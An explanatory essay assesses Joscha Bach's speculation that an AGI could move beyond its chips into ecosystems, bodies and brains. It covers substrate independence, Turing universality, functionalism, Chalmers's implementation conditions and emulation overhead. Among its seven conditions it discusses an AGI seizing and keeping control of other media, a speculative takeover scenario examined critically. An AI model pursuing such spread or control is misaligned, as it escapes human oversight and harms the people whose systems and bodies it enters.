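# Substrate-independent artificial general intelligence and the claim that it could spread to everything that computes

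## The claim and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do about the full range of intellectual work that people do. Present AI systems run on silicon chips, and most discussion of AGI assumes that it would too. Some writers think an AGI that understood how it works could leave its chips and continue running in anything else that processes information, including living things. A substrate is the physical medium that carries out a computation, such as silicon chips or neurons. These writers base their claim on substrate independence, the thesis that what a system computes, and therefore its intelligence, depends on how the system is organised and not on what it is made of.

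Joscha Bach, a cognitive scientist and AI researcher who founded the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, has made the most explicit statement of the claim. In August 2023, he said on episode 392 of the Lex Fridman Podcast that "the end game of AGI is substrate agnostic" and that an AGI is likely to "virtualize itself into any environment that can compute" (*Transcript for Joscha Bach*). In ordinary computing, virtualising a machine means running it as software inside another machine, so that its programs work as before on hardware they were not written for. Bach extends the term to ecosystems, human bodies and human brains.

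### How Bach gets there

The remark about substrates came at the end of a long speculation. Fridman had been reading aloud from a series of Bach's tweets, which began with the senses and went on to the idea that the mental representations of people close to each other might interact directly. Bach then talked about forests. Plant cells pass signals to their neighbours, he said, a fungus living beside a tree could probably piggyback on those signals, and over a long enough time the roots and fungi of a forest might form something like a biological internet. He called all this "completely speculative". In the last tweet, Bach had wondered whether self-improving AGI might saturate physical environments with intelligence until individual minds could hardly stay separate. He made the remark when Fridman asked what that would look like.

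The steps are few. People build an AGI, and it is smart enough to understand how AGI works. It becomes better than people at AGI research and takes over the building of the next generation. It comes to understand its own implementation completely, and also how computation works in nature and how to build new feedback loops that can serve as its own circuits. So it moves beyond silicon, into ecosystems, bodies and brains, and merges with whatever agency it finds there. (The published transcript carries a warning about errors and has a "not" in two of these sentences that the rest of the passage contradicts. The steps here follow the evident sense.)

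Bach saw the end result as a kind of Gaia, a single mind built over all the digital and biological computation on Earth. Almost every grain of sand could take part in computation that the AI had started. Everything on the planet would share one model of what was happening there, and a person living within it could not escape it. Fridman supposed that people would then stop noticing themselves as distinct beings, but Bach thought a conscious mind would still notice itself as an observer, although its boundary might no longer be clear-cut. He also thought the planetary mind would still be subject to physics. It would be a representation of the world, coarser and much slower than the world itself.

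Bach introduced the whole answer as "just a vague possibility", but a few sentences later he called the AGI's move into other media likely. The two statements are consistent if the second is conditional. Bach thinks an AGI would probably spread if someone built one and it came to understand computation this well, but he regards the entire chain of events as merely possible. It would therefore be unfair to treat the passage as a forecast. The conditional still needs a defence, though, and the podcast offers little of one. The weak step is from understanding a medium to moving into it. A meteorologist may understand a thunderstorm in great detail and have no means of steering it, let alone using it to compute.

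Bach made the case with fewer reservations earlier the same year in The Jim Rutt Show's *Currents 083* (2023), an interview released on 28 February. The show's *Transcript of Currents 083* is rough, but his reasoning is clear. The host, Jim Rutt, asked what purpose a community of intelligences far beyond ours might adopt. Bach answered that the underlying purpose of life on Earth is to hold off entropy, the drift of ordered things into disorder, and that life had settled the planet in doing so. He said people can now make minerals think by etching structures into them finer than the wavelength of light. Once this principle spreads, he said, it will probably not stop at digital substrates, because an intelligence that understands how it works can extend itself into any substrate that computes. It would be everywhere, and he would then call it general intelligence, without the word "artificial".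 The resulting planetary mind would probably integrate the minds of the organisms already here, and he has both hopes and fears about that outcome.

Both versions depend on self-understanding. In the Fridman interview, the AGI spreads because it is able to. The earlier version comes closer to giving a motive, since it presents the spread of AI as a continuation of what life has always done.

### What counts as computing

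The claim's meaning depends heavily on the phrase "any environment that can compute", which Bach's later interviews help to clarify. In *EP 334 Worldviews*, he told Rutt that a system is computational if one can describe it by its states and the transitions between them. By that standard, a pond and a falling stone both compute. He distinguished this from the narrower notion of universal computation, which requires an architecture that can string arbitrary states together. A computer has such an architecture because its memory holds a state, its program specifies how each state leads to the next, and the programmer can choose both. Given enough time and memory, it can carry out any computation that another machine can, but Bach added that memory runs out. No computer that people could build in the solar system would hold a simulation of a universe like ours.

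To spread to a new medium, an AGI must be able to set the medium's states and arrange its transitions to match the AGI's own. If "can compute" means only "has states that change", the claim covers everything in the universe, and it is false of most of it in its present state. A narrower reading makes the claim more believable, but it then covers much less, and how much less depends on the medium.

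In organism.earth's interview *How a Spiritual Worldview Explains Consciousness* (2025), Bach argued that every cell can send conditional messages to its neighbours, so a multicellular organism can process arbitrary information in arbitrary ways if its cells agree on how to do it. Living tissue would then qualify in the narrow sense, at least in principle. On his account, living things differ from dead matter because self-organising software already runs on them. A grain of sand has no such software, which may be why he spoke on the Lex Fridman Podcast of the AI starting computation there.

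We can sort these media into computational layers, the kinds of medium or levels of organisation that process information: culture, institutions, digital machines, living tissue, ordinary matter and quantum systems. When Bach describes the spread of an AGI, he talks about the middle of that range, from digital machines through living tissue to sand. He thinks the higher layers, culture and institutions, compute too. He told organism.earth's interviewer that a society is software in a way, and he told Rutt that money is best understood as an AI, a mechanism that hands out rewards to people and organisations much as dopamine does in a brain. But the view that money computes does not imply that an AGI could move into it.

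The widest reading of the claim, which has no clear author, covers everything from memes (the ideas, tunes and habits that people copy from one another) to quantum systems. Bach doesn't support the quantum end in the Fridman interview; when he speculated there about how telepathy could work, he preferred ordinary biological signalling to undiscovered quantum processes. Roman Leventov's essay *Properties of current AIs and some predictions of the evolution of AI* covers the same range for a different purpose. Leventov uses the free energy principle, a theory on which almost anything with a boundary between itself and its surroundings counts as an agent, and behaves on average as if it were keeping its surprise at those surroundings low. A quantum system qualifies if it is approximately separable from the rest of the universe. Leventov includes memes because developers' beliefs help to steer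 each successive version of an AI model, and he counts those beliefs among the internal states of the whole lineage. He argues that one theory can describe agents at every scale, which is a separate question from whether one agent could move between scales.

### Influencing, storing and running

"Spreading into" a medium can mean at least three things, and they differ enormously in difficulty.

An AGI influences a medium when it changes what happens there. In the 2023 interview, for example, Rutt said he had asked ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, to draft his resignation letter from a board of advisors, revised the prompt, and sent the second draft. The program changed what happened in an institution even though no part of the program was in it.

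An AGI stores itself in a medium when it keeps a copy there. Bach's example is a code editor that someone deletes from a laptop and later downloads again. Once deleted, the program does nothing on that laptop, but a full recipe for it exists elsewhere and is enough to bring it back. He noted that this works because people designed the editor so that its ingredients can be stored this way. A fungal spore is a less perfect store because the mushroom that grows from it has an equivalent structure but differs slightly, owing to different soil and a different history. Storing a person this way would lose even more.

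An artificial general intelligence runs in a medium when the medium carries out the intelligence's own computation. A chess program moved from a desktop computer to a phone is running on the phone if the phone works out its moves. A system can keep running even when its material changes completely. Bach pointed out to organism.earth's interviewer that money once used coins as its substrate and now largely uses computer accounts, and it still works.

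Bach's example of Rome shows the difference between storage, influence and running. He said the ghost of Roman civilisation is still around. Books preserve descriptions of Roman society, and people who had read such books drew on them when they designed the United States. Rome is therefore stored and has had influence, but it no longer runs on people in the sense of controlling a region of physical reality. It is easy to confuse influence with running when discussing AGI, too. Bach's planetary mind has to be running, so a world full of AI-written text, or of AI files on hard disks, would not amount to it.

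### Seven conditions

For an AGI to do what Bach describes, seven things have to be true.

1. Intelligence can run on more than one material. If intelligence depended on some peculiarity of silicon or of neurons, an AGI could act on other media only from outside.

2. The AGI understands itself well enough to move. Bach assumes this, and it does not follow from general ability. People do the full range of human intellectual work and still cannot write down how a brain does it. Copying a file to a similar computer takes no self-understanding at all, whereas rebuilding the same intelligence out of cells would take a great deal.

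3. The medium has the capacity. It must have enough memory to hold the intelligence and enough working parts to carry out its operations.

4. The AGI can gain control of the medium, and keep it. Bach's own illustration of a takeover is cordyceps, a fungus that reprograms the brains of ants. Many of the fungal cells die in the attempt, because the ant has an immune system. Computers have owners and passwords, and noise is a further obstacle: as Bach observed in the same interview, the more random a substrate becomes, the more error correction its software needs.

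5. The intelligence runs there fast enough to matter. In a medium a million times slower than the original, an answer that used to take one second would take eleven and a half days. Bach made a related point about trees to The Jim Rutt Show's host. They may learn and in some sense think, but their signals creep from cell to adjacent cell, so a tree makes relatively few decisions in its lifetime.

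6. The parts act as one agent. A million copies that went their separate ways would be a population. Bach treats this as a matter of degree, with a family or a shared house becoming an agent to the extent that its members act coherently.

7. The AGI has a reason to spread. An AGI with plenty of chips might have no use for a slow computer made of moss.

The claim is true only if all seven conditions hold, which makes it less likely than it sounds. If each condition had an 80% chance of holding and they were independent, the chance of all seven holding would be about 21% (0.8⁷). These numbers are made up, and the conditions are surely not independent, because an AGI that understood itself thoroughly would also be better at gaining control of things. But however the conditions are correlated, the claim can't be more likely than its least likely condition. If the chance that an AGI could gain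 control of a forest is 1%, the chance that it comes to run in the forest is at most 1%.

Capacity, control and speed also have to be assessed separately for each medium, such as chips, brains or sand, because an AGI might easily meet the requirements in one and fall far short in another. The self-understanding it needs varies too, since some moves require more than others. Unity concerns all the places the AGI occupies, taken together.

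Weaker claims get by with less.

| Condition | To influence a medium | To store itself there | To run there as part of one mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence can run on more than one material | No | No | Yes |
| Self-understanding | No | Enough to make a complete copy | Yes |
| Capacity | No | Memory only | Memory and processing |
| Control | Some way of acting on it | A way to write to it and read it back | Yes, over the steps of the computation |
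| Speed | No | No | Yes |
| Acting as one agent | No | No | Yes |
| A reason to spread | No, influence can be a side effect | Yes | Yes |

The influence column lists almost no requirements, and systems far short of AGI can meet the few it does list, as Rutt's letter shows. The table omits one requirement for storage. A copy in a medium that cannot run it is useless until something else reads it back into a medium that can, so an AGI that had written itself into a billion grains of sand would still need a computer to run.

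## Why the same intelligence might run on different materials

The first of the seven conditions is that intelligence can run on more than one material. The case for this substrate independence needs both a theorem that Alan Turing proved in 1936 and a view of the mind that Hilary Putnam developed in the 1960s. Putnam's view is popular but contested.

### Universal machines

Turing, a British mathematician, imagined a simple device for following rules, now called a Turing machine. It has a tape divided into squares that can hold symbols, a head that reads one square at a time, and a finite number of internal states. For each combination of state and symbol, a table specifies what to write in the square, which way to move and which state to enter next. For example, a machine in state 3 that reads a 1 might write a 0, move right and enter state 5. Turing thought that any procedure a clerk could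 carry out with pencil and paper by following definite instructions could be written as such a table. This is the Church-Turing thesis, and most mathematicians accept it, though nobody can strictly prove it because "definite instructions" is an informal idea.

The table is a finite piece of text, so it can go on a tape. Turing used this to design a machine that imitates all the others. Its tape holds a description of the machine to imitate, along with that machine's current state and the contents of its tape. The universal machine looks up the line of the description that applies, makes the change it calls for, and then looks up the next one. It needs a different description to imitate a different machine, but no new parts.

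Any two universal machines, A and B, can therefore imitate each other. Like every Turing machine, B has a finite table, so A can imitate B once somebody writes that table on A's tape. B can imitate A in the same way, so each can compute whatever the other can. The proof doesn't depend on what the tape is made of. It does assume unlimited memory and time, and it doesn't establish how much slower the imitation will be or how much more energy it will use.

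A medium needs surprisingly little to qualify. Any digital computation breaks down into elementary logical operations, such as NOT (turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1) and AND (give a 1 only if both inputs are 1), plus some way of remembering results. Fagan (2026), in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, builds these out of any smoothly changing quantity x that obeys an equation like

x′ = −x + σ(−wv + b)

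Here x′ is the rate at which x changes, v is the input, w and b are adjustable constants, and σ is an S-shaped function that levels off at a low value and a high value. With suitable constants, x falls when the input is high and rises when it is low, which makes a NOT gate. If two inputs both push x upwards and the threshold is high enough, x rises only when both are high, which makes an AND gate. If two such quantities each boost themselves and suppress the other, they settle into one of two stable patterns, which can store one bit. The quantity could be a voltage or, in principle, the concentration of a chemical. But each input has to stay constant until x settles, so computation is slower in a medium that settles slowly.

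Universality has limits. Turing proved that no machine can work out, for every program, whether that program will ever stop. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, adds that digital computers can generally only approximate processes that involve continuous quantities, chance or chaos, and that brains may depend on some of these. That matters a good deal for putting a brain on a chip, but much less for running an AGI on ordinary chips, because such an AGI is already a digital program.

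Engineers had to create the clean separation between program and hardware, though, and some hardware lacks it. Seth recalls experiments in which Adrian Thompson used a form of artificial evolution to configure reprogrammable chips. Some of the resulting circuits relied on the position of their components relative to the chip's power supply. Others depended on the temperature of the room, and Thompson tried to remove this dependence by evolving them in fridges set to different temperatures. Such a circuit might well stop working if someone copied its wiring to another chip. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, uses the term "mortal computation" for software that is lost when its particular hardware fails. If engineers built an AGI that way to save energy, other machines might still run an approximation of it, but nobody could simply transfer the original.

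### Minds defined by what their states do

In the 1950s, several philosophers held that each kind of mental state is a kind of brain activity. Their stock example was pain, which they identified with firing in C-fibres, a class of thin nerve fibre. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam objected that this rules out pain in creatures built differently from us. An octopus has a nervous system very unlike ours and can plausibly feel pain, and we can imagine a creature from another planet that feels pain without any nerve fibres.

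His alternative was functionalism, the view that a mental state's causal role makes it the state it is. On this view, pain is the state that injury tends to cause and that tends to cause distress, a wish for it to stop, and attempts to get away from its source. Whatever plays that role in a creature is that creature's pain. The claim that different physical states can play the same role is called multiple realisability. Turing had made the related point in 1950 that electricity, though used by both brains and modern computers, cannot be of much theoretical importance, because Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a computer planned in the nineteenth century, was to be entirely mechanical.

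The philosophers William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale doubted the evidence from animals, pointing out that neuroscientists can learn about one species by studying another because their brains have a lot in common. Another objection is that octopus pain and human pain may be different states with the same name. Computers are a clearer example than octopuses, since a chess program can make the same moves on two chips with quite different circuits.

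Something can be multiply realisable without being realisable in every material. In *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, Pober and Schwitzgebel note that people make cups from glass or ceramic but can't make one from air. They prefer the term "substrate flexibility", which comes in degrees and depends on how finely we describe the thing. For example, a corkscrew can be made from many materials, but far fewer will do if it has to be moulded plastic in one exact shape.

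The same goes for "the same intelligence". If it means the ability to do the full range of human intellectual work, we should expect many materials to be suitable. If it means a particular AGI with all its memories and habits of judgement, fewer materials are suitable, and fewer still if the AGI must also answer within a second. Bach's planetary mind requires at least the second meaning, because an AGI that merely caused an unrelated intelligence to arise in a forest would not have moved there.

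### From the same function to the same intelligence

We can now put the case for the first condition in five lines.

1. A universal computer with enough time and memory can carry out any computation that another computer can.
2. An AGI running on silicon chips is a computation.
3. So any other medium that works as a universal computer, with enough time and memory, can carry out the AGI's computation.
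4. Whether a system is intelligent, and which intelligence it is, depends only on the computation it carries out.
5. So the same intelligence can be present in that other medium.

Lines 1 to 3 are about computing the same function. Line 4 moves from there to having the same intelligence, which is a computational form of functionalism, and Turing's theorem does not support it. Even a very detailed computer simulation of a stomach would not digest anything, because digestion requires breaking down particular chemicals, but a computer that simulates adding two numbers has added them. Line 4 is plausible to the extent that intelligence is like addition in this respect.

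The kind of intelligence at issue here mostly doesn't depend on a particular material. The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini contrasts mousetraps with computers. A mousetrap can use a spring or glue, but it has to take in a mouse, whereas a computer can take in voltages, holes in a card or anything else that carries the right distinctions. An AGI's work is intellectual, so its inputs and outputs are things like text, plans and designs, which can take almost any physical form. Manual work such as surgery is different, and an AGI that moved into a medium without hands would need access to external ones to do it.

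The universal machine that Turing described goes through the states of the machine it is imitating, one after another, so it reproduces the steps as well as the answers. This matters because giving the right answers might not be enough for intelligence. In principle, an enormous table listing a reply to every possible conversation could pass for a thoughtful speaker, but few people would say that the table thinks. Universal machines don't have to work like the table, so this objection doesn't rule out the same intelligence running on different materials.

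Whether a human mind is a computation is an old and unsettled dispute, but an AGI running on ordinary chips is a computation by construction. It is therefore easier to argue that an AGI could run on other materials than that a human mind could run on silicon, and arguments about uploading people don't apply directly to AGI.

### Computation, behaviour and consciousness

People use "substrate independence" for at least three claims. The weakest, line 3 above, is that the same computation can run on different materials. Every program that runs on two kinds of chip is an example.

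A stronger thesis is that different materials can produce the same intelligent behaviour. Seth takes intelligence to be a matter of what a system can do, and cites the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who define it as the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". On that definition, performing the same computation is most of what a system needs to be equally intelligent, but it also needs suitable connections to the world and enough speed. A copy of a chess program that took a century per move would carry out the same computation but lose every timed game.

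The strongest thesis is that systems made of different materials can be conscious, meaning that there is something it is like to be them. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) states it in words Bostrom had written two decades earlier: "mental states can supervene on any of a broad class of physical substrates". (Mental states supervene on physical ones if the mental states can't differ unless the physical ones do.) On this view, a system can have conscious experiences if it implements "the right sort of computational structures and processes", and silicon processors could in principle do this, as carbon-based neurons do. Bostrom and Shulman offer their propositions very tentatively, and this one covers a broad class of materials, not all of them.

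The claim about spreading needs only the first two theses. An AGI that took over a forest and thought there without feeling anything would still have spread to the forest. Whether it felt anything would affect how we ought to treat it and whether Bach's planetary mind would notice itself as an observer.

The third thesis draws most of the philosophical criticism. Seth argues for biological naturalism, the view that only living systems can be conscious, though perhaps not all of them are. He disputes a well-known thought experiment in which surgeons replace a person's brain cells one by one with silicon parts that respond to every input as the originals did. The argument is that silicon must be able to support consciousness, because the person's behaviour never changes and it seems odd to suppose that consciousness fades away unnoticed. Seth doubts that such parts are possible. Nitric oxide,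 one of the brain's chemical messengers, passes freely through cell membranes, so a replacement would have to detect it at an unmanageable number of places. Some neurons also appear to fire partly to protect themselves from harmful by-products of their metabolism, which ties their signalling to staying alive. He accepts that none of this proves silicon incapable of consciousness.

Pober and Schwitzgebel agree with these objections to the replacement story and defend substrate flexibility with a different argument. The observable universe has about a trillion galaxies. Even if only one in a billion ever produces a technological civilisation, there would be a thousand civilisations capable of complex communication and cooperation. These species would probably not all have the same building blocks, because different planets favour different chemistry. In clouds of sulphuric acid, for example,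 silicon could do some of what oxygen and nitrogen do in our bodies. It would be suspiciously lucky if ours were the only chemistry that gave rise to consciousness. This last step is a Copernican principle, similar to the assumption in cosmology that the Earth has no special position, and it holds only until somebody finds evidence to the contrary.

The argument is good against the view that consciousness needs our exact chemistry, but it does little to challenge biological naturalism, because all thousand species are alive and Seth allows that life need not be carbon-based. The argument also does not extend to computers. Pober thinks we should assume that present-day chips cannot support consciousness until we have a reason to think otherwise, while Schwitzgebel sees no good reason to exclude computers whose behaviour is sophisticated enough.

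None of this weakens the first two theses much. The biological objections concern the difficulty of making silicon do everything a neuron does. To run an AGI, living tissue would need to carry out the AGI's logical operations reliably, and most of what makes neurons hard to copy would be irrelevant to that task or would interfere with it.

### Why a stone does not run every program

Line 3 of the argument applies to a medium that works as a universal computer, so its scope depends on what counts as computing. In 1988, Putnam, by then a critic of the view he had founded, argued that every ordinary object runs every program of a certain simple kind. A few years later, the philosopher John Searle claimed that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because the wall has so many molecules that some pattern in their movements must match the program's structure. If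 they were right, we would learn nothing about an object from being told that it computes.

A light with a push button shows how this works. The light has two states, off and on. A push switches it from one to the other, and without a push it stays as it is. If the light is off at first and somebody pushes the button, leaves it alone for one step, and then pushes it again, the sequence of states is off, on, on, off.

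The molecules in a nearby stone are always jostling, so at the same four moments the stone is in four slightly different physical states, s0, s1, s2 and s3. If we label s0 and s3 "off" and s1 and s2 "on", the stone has also gone off, on, on, off, and has apparently carried out the same computation as the light. The same method works for a longer run of a more complicated program, since we can label the stone's states however we like.

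The Australian philosopher David Chalmers replied in the 1990s that an object implements a program only if it would also have made the right transitions from other states and with other inputs, beyond matching what happened on one occasion. The stone clearly does not meet this condition.

| Step | What happened | Light | Stone, with labels | Light, if the person had done the opposite | Stone, if the person had done the opposite |
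|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Push | On | On | Off | On |
| 2 | No push | On | On | Off | On |
| 3 | Push | Off | Off | On | Off |

The stone has no connection to the button, so its states change in the same way whether or not anyone pushes the button, and they fail to match the light's in all three alternatives. They also fail to match from a different starting state. If somebody had secretly switched the light off just before step 2, the light would have stayed off, since nobody pushed the button. But if we could put the stone back into s0, which we labelled "off", it would presumably move to s1 again, which counts as "on".

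Chalmers found that this requirement was still too weak. With the right labels, any object that contains a reliable clock and a dial that stays where someone sets it would make all the right transitions for any program that takes no input. He therefore added that a program's state usually has many parts, such as the separate bits in a memory, and that each part must correspond to a distinct part of the object. A memory of only 300 bits has 2³⁰⁰ possible states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so nobody could satisfy this condition by labelling states one at a time. The object needs 300 parts that affect one another in the way the program requires.

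There is also a practical reason to discount the stone, which is that we could label its states only because we already knew what the light had done. To make a stone "play chess", somebody would have to work out the moves on a real computer and then write the labels to fit, so the stone would contribute nothing.

Without a condition like Chalmers's, Bach's phrase "any environment that can compute" would exclude nothing. Every stone would already be running every AGI that anybody could write, so an AGI would have nowhere left to spread. Bach's looser sense of computing, which includes falling stones, doesn't prevent this result. His narrower sense, universal computation, comes much closer to what Chalmers requires. With the condition in place, we can test a medium by changing one part and checking whether the other parts respond as the program requires. A stone in its natural condition and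 a wall both fail this test.

Some philosophers would go further. Seth describes an argument by Derek Shiller, who wants to rule out that a bucket of water briefly has a mind because its swirling happens to mirror the organisation of a brain. Shiller requires, among other things, that a system's parts play their roles through their own causal powers, and he thinks current neural network models don't meet his requirements. These may be sensible requirements for having a mind, but they would be too strict as a test of whether a system could run an AGI, because present-day networks already do a great deal of intellectual work on chips.

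### A physical objection

Fagan approaches the subject from physics and defines intelligence in a way that makes the material matter. On this account, a physical system stores information by settling into one of several stable conditions, rather as a ball comes to rest in one of several valleys. To erase the information is to merge the valleys, and the system then has to pass some conserved quantity, such as energy or angular momentum, to its surroundings. For equally likely alternatives, the least energy needed to erase one bit is

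E = F × α × ln 2

where α is a physical constant belonging to the quantity that leaves the system, and F measures how hard the surroundings make it to get rid of. For ordinary computers, the quantity is heat, F is the temperature and α is Boltzmann's constant, and the formula gives the familiar Landauer limit. If the quantity is angular momentum, F is a frequency and α is the reduced Planck constant. At a billion radians per second, one bit would then cost about 7 × 10⁻²⁶ joules, roughly 40,000 times less than the minimum for heat at room temperature. At 10¹⁵ radians per second, it would cost about 25 times more than that minimum.

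Fagan then defines a system's intelligence as the useful work it does divided by the information it irreversibly processes. Two systems that perform a task equally well can therefore differ in intelligence if one erases more information. In a small simulation, one system identified the frequency of an incoming signal using a set of oscillators, where the one closest in frequency synchronised with the signal. The other was an idealised digital circuit that counted the time between the signal's zero crossings and reset its counter at each one. Each reset erases every bit in the counter, so a 16-bit counter that resets 100 times erases at least 1,600 bits. Both systems identified every frequency correctly, but the oscillators were about a thousand times more intelligent by this measure.

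The thousandfold figure is shaky. Fagan uses different proxies to estimate irreversible processing in different systems, and says the proxies need not agree numerically from one system to another. The task also suits oscillators unusually well. Even if the figure is right, it barely affects the case for substrate independence, because both materials computed the same function without error, as the first thesis predicts. The claim that they differed in intelligence comes entirely from the definition. By that definition, a chess program would become more intelligent if its owner bought a more efficient chip, even if it kept playing exactly the same moves, whereas most people would say it had become more efficient.

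The objection therefore concerns efficiency and doesn't refute substrate independence. Efficiency could still matter a great deal in practice. A medium with a fixed supply of energy can perform only so many irreversible steps per second, and if each step uses a lot of energy, an AGI running on it may be too slow to be useful. This affects whether the medium meets the conditions about capacity and speed.

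Fagan also argues that no physical system can have a complete model of itself, whereas Bach's AGI comes to understand its own implementation completely. Fagan reasons that a system has a finite number of stable states in which to keep records, and each is compatible with a vast number of microscopic arrangements, so the system can never tell from its records which arrangement it is in. This rules out self-knowledge down to the last atom. But an AGI could still move to another computer, because it would only have to take its program and stored data, which are the same in every arrangement compatible with a given state.

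## What it takes to move an intelligence to a different medium

Copying an AGI's program and stored data to a new medium is enough to move it only if the new medium can run the program. Many things that compute in Bach's loose sense can't run arbitrary programs, and some that can would take centuries to run this one.

### What a medium must offer

The medium needs states that are different enough to tell apart. Each cell in a memory chip holds either a lot of charge or very little, and a circuit can detect which. A glass of water lacks such states because it soon settles back to the same flat surface however you stir it, and nobody could find out afterwards which way you had stirred.

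Something outside the medium must be able to set how one state leads to the next. Loading a new program into a laptop does this. The chip in a cheap quartz watch has distinct states, some memory and a battery, but its makers fixed the sequence of states in the wiring, so it can only count seconds.

Memory has to hold data until the program needs it. A hard disk keeps its contents for years, whereas ripples on a pond soon die away. Fading memory is good enough if something keeps renewing it. An ordinary computer's main memory leaks charge and would soon go blank if circuits didn't rewrite it many times a second.

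Errors in the new medium must be rare or correctable. Digital chips restore each signal to a clean high or low voltage at every step, so small disturbances don't add up. Analogue chips, which represent numbers by continuous quantities such as currents, lack this step. *Selective KV Cache Protection for Noise-Resilient LLM Inference on Analog Compute-In-Memory Systems* (2026) reports that analogue noise raised the average perplexity of nine language models from 11.06 to 33.91. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next words a model is choosing between. Moving the calculations for the earliest and most recent parts of the text to a more precise digital circuit lowered the average to 11.95.

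Data must be able to get in and out of the new medium. Fagan calls the variables through which a system and its surroundings affect each other "ports". An ordinary server's network sockets are an example. If someone removed the sockets and sealed the case, the server would compute as well as before, but an AGI elsewhere could neither enter it nor receive data from it.

The medium also needs a steady supply of usable energy, because every irreversible step of a computation uses some. A living cell gets this energy from food, but a grain of sand at the same temperature as its surroundings has no such source, so an AI would have to power any computation there from outside.

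An AGI could sometimes supply what a medium lacks. Chipmakers already turn quartz sand into something that meets all six requirements by purifying the silicon in it and etching circuits. But for an AGI, doing the same to a beach would mean building new computers there, which takes factories as well as understanding.

### Emulation overhead

Universality guarantees that one suitable medium can imitate another, but the imitation may need too much extra time, memory and energy to be practical. These extra requirements are called emulation overhead.

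Theorists' general rule for moving a computation between different kinds of machine is the invariance thesis. As *Strong Call by Value is Reasonable for Time* (Biernacka, Charatonik and Drab, 2021) states it, all reasonable models of computation can simulate each other with at most polynomial overhead in time and a constant factor in memory. Polynomial overhead means that a computation of N steps takes at most about c × Nᵏ steps on the other machine, where c and k are fixed numbers. This grows much more slowly than an exponential such as 2ᴺ. If N is 100, N² is 10,000, whereas 2ᴺ is about 10³⁰.

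*Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (2026) points out that "reasonable" has no settled definition. Some theoretical models can add numbers of any size in a single step, but real computers appear to take longer over larger ones. For particular pairs of machines, mathematicians have proved how many steps are enough for one to imitate the other. Dershowitz and Falkovich (2012), in *A Formalization and Proof of the Extended Church-Turing Thesis*, use the result that a Turing machine with several tapes can imitate N steps of a random-access machine in about N² steps. (A random-access machine is an idealised ordinary computer that can jump straight to any place in its memory, whereas a Turing machine has to wind its tapes to get there.) Turing machines can imitate one another in fewer steps. In 1966, F. C. Hennie and R. E. Stearns showed that a universal machine with several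 tapes needs only about C × N × log N steps, where C depends on the machine it is imitating and not on the length of the input. For 100 billion steps, the logarithm is only about 37, so the slowdown in practice depends mostly on C.

Such constants can make a program useless, though theorists usually ignore them. In *Slowly booting full Linux on the intel 4004* (2025), Grinberg describes running Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, on a 4-bit chip from 1971 by making the chip imitate an old workstation, the DECstation 2100. According to the technology site HotHardware, the workstation's processor handles 32 bits at a time and runs at 8 MHz, while the 4004 handles 4 bits and runs at 0.79 MHz. The 4004's clock is therefore ten times slower, and a single 32-bit addition requires at least eight smaller ones. The SCSS Treasures Catalog of Trinity College Dublin adds that the chip has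 no instructions for AND or OR, so Grinberg's program has to build them from other operations. Linux did boot, with 16 MB of added memory, but Tom's Hardware's *Linux takes 4.76 days to boot on an ancient Intel 4004 CPU* reports that a simple list of files then took another 16 hours.

Overheads multiply when one emulation runs inside another. A developer called Sammyuri built a language model with about 5 million parameters inside the video game Minecraft, using blocks that pass signals to one another. According to TechSpot's *Gamer builds functional version of ChatGPT inside Minecraft using 439 million blocks*, the model takes about two hours to respond when the game runs at 40,000 times its normal speed. At normal speed, it would take more than ten years. A laptop running a model this small directly would respond almost at once.

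### An example model

We can estimate what a medium would need for a much larger system from a hypothetical AI model with 1 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. At 4 bits each, the parameters take up 4 trillion bits, which is 500 gigabytes (GB) at 8 bits to the byte.

The model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Like many current models, it uses only some of its parameters, here 50 billion, for each token. Each of these is used in one multiplication and one addition, so a token needs about 100 billion operations. This estimate leaves out some smaller computations, such as those that relate the token to earlier text. Dividing the operations per token by the medium's speed in operations per second gives the time per token.

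| Operations per second | Time per token | Time for a 500-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 0.1 milliseconds | 0.05 seconds |
| 10⁹ | 100 seconds | About 14 hours |
| 10³ | About 3 years | About 1,600 years |

The top row is roughly the speed of one high-end AI chip at low precision. The bottom row is slower than ENIAC, a 1945 electronic computer that could do about 5,000 additions a second. Nobody knows how large an AGI would be, but one that needed a hundredth as many operations would still take about 12 days per token at the speed in the bottom row.

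Real speeds are lower because the parameters have to travel from memory to the circuits that use them. In *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration*, DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues (2025) note that graphics processors (GPUs), the usual chips for AI, need to keep moving parameters this way while a model runs. The example model uses 25 GB of parameters per token. If memory delivers 5,000 GB a second, fetching them takes 5 milliseconds, 50 times longer than the arithmetic. A chip can serve many users with each fetch, but this doesn't speed up any one user's answer.

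Even a polynomial slowdown can make the model impractical to run. If a machine needed N² steps to imitate N steps of an ordinary computer, the model's 100 billion steps per token would become 10²². Even at 10¹⁵ steps a second, each token would take about 116 days.

### Copying, rewriting and teaching

The simplest way to move an intelligence is to copy its program exactly. Kleiner (2024), in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, explains why this usually works between computers. Each family of processors has an instruction set, a list of the operations its members can carry out. Programming tools translate software into those operations, so the same program runs on every processor in the family, however much their designs differ. If the destination has a different instruction set, an exact copy needs an emulator, which adds overhead.

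Rewriting avoids much of the overhead. The parameters and the overall calculation stay the same, but a programmer writes new instructions that suit the new hardware. The programmer has to understand what the program calculates and how the hardware works, but not why the calculation produces intelligent answers. The new version can round numbers slightly differently. In *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (2025), Abreu, Zhu and colleagues replaced a small language model's GPU code with simpler standard operations, and its average test score fell by 0.4%.

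The third route is distillation, training a new system (the student) to reproduce the behaviour of the old one (the teacher). The teacher produces answers to many inputs, and a training procedure adjusts the student until its answers are close to the teacher's. Nobody has to understand how either system works inside, so distillation could be used on unfamiliar media, provided training can change them.

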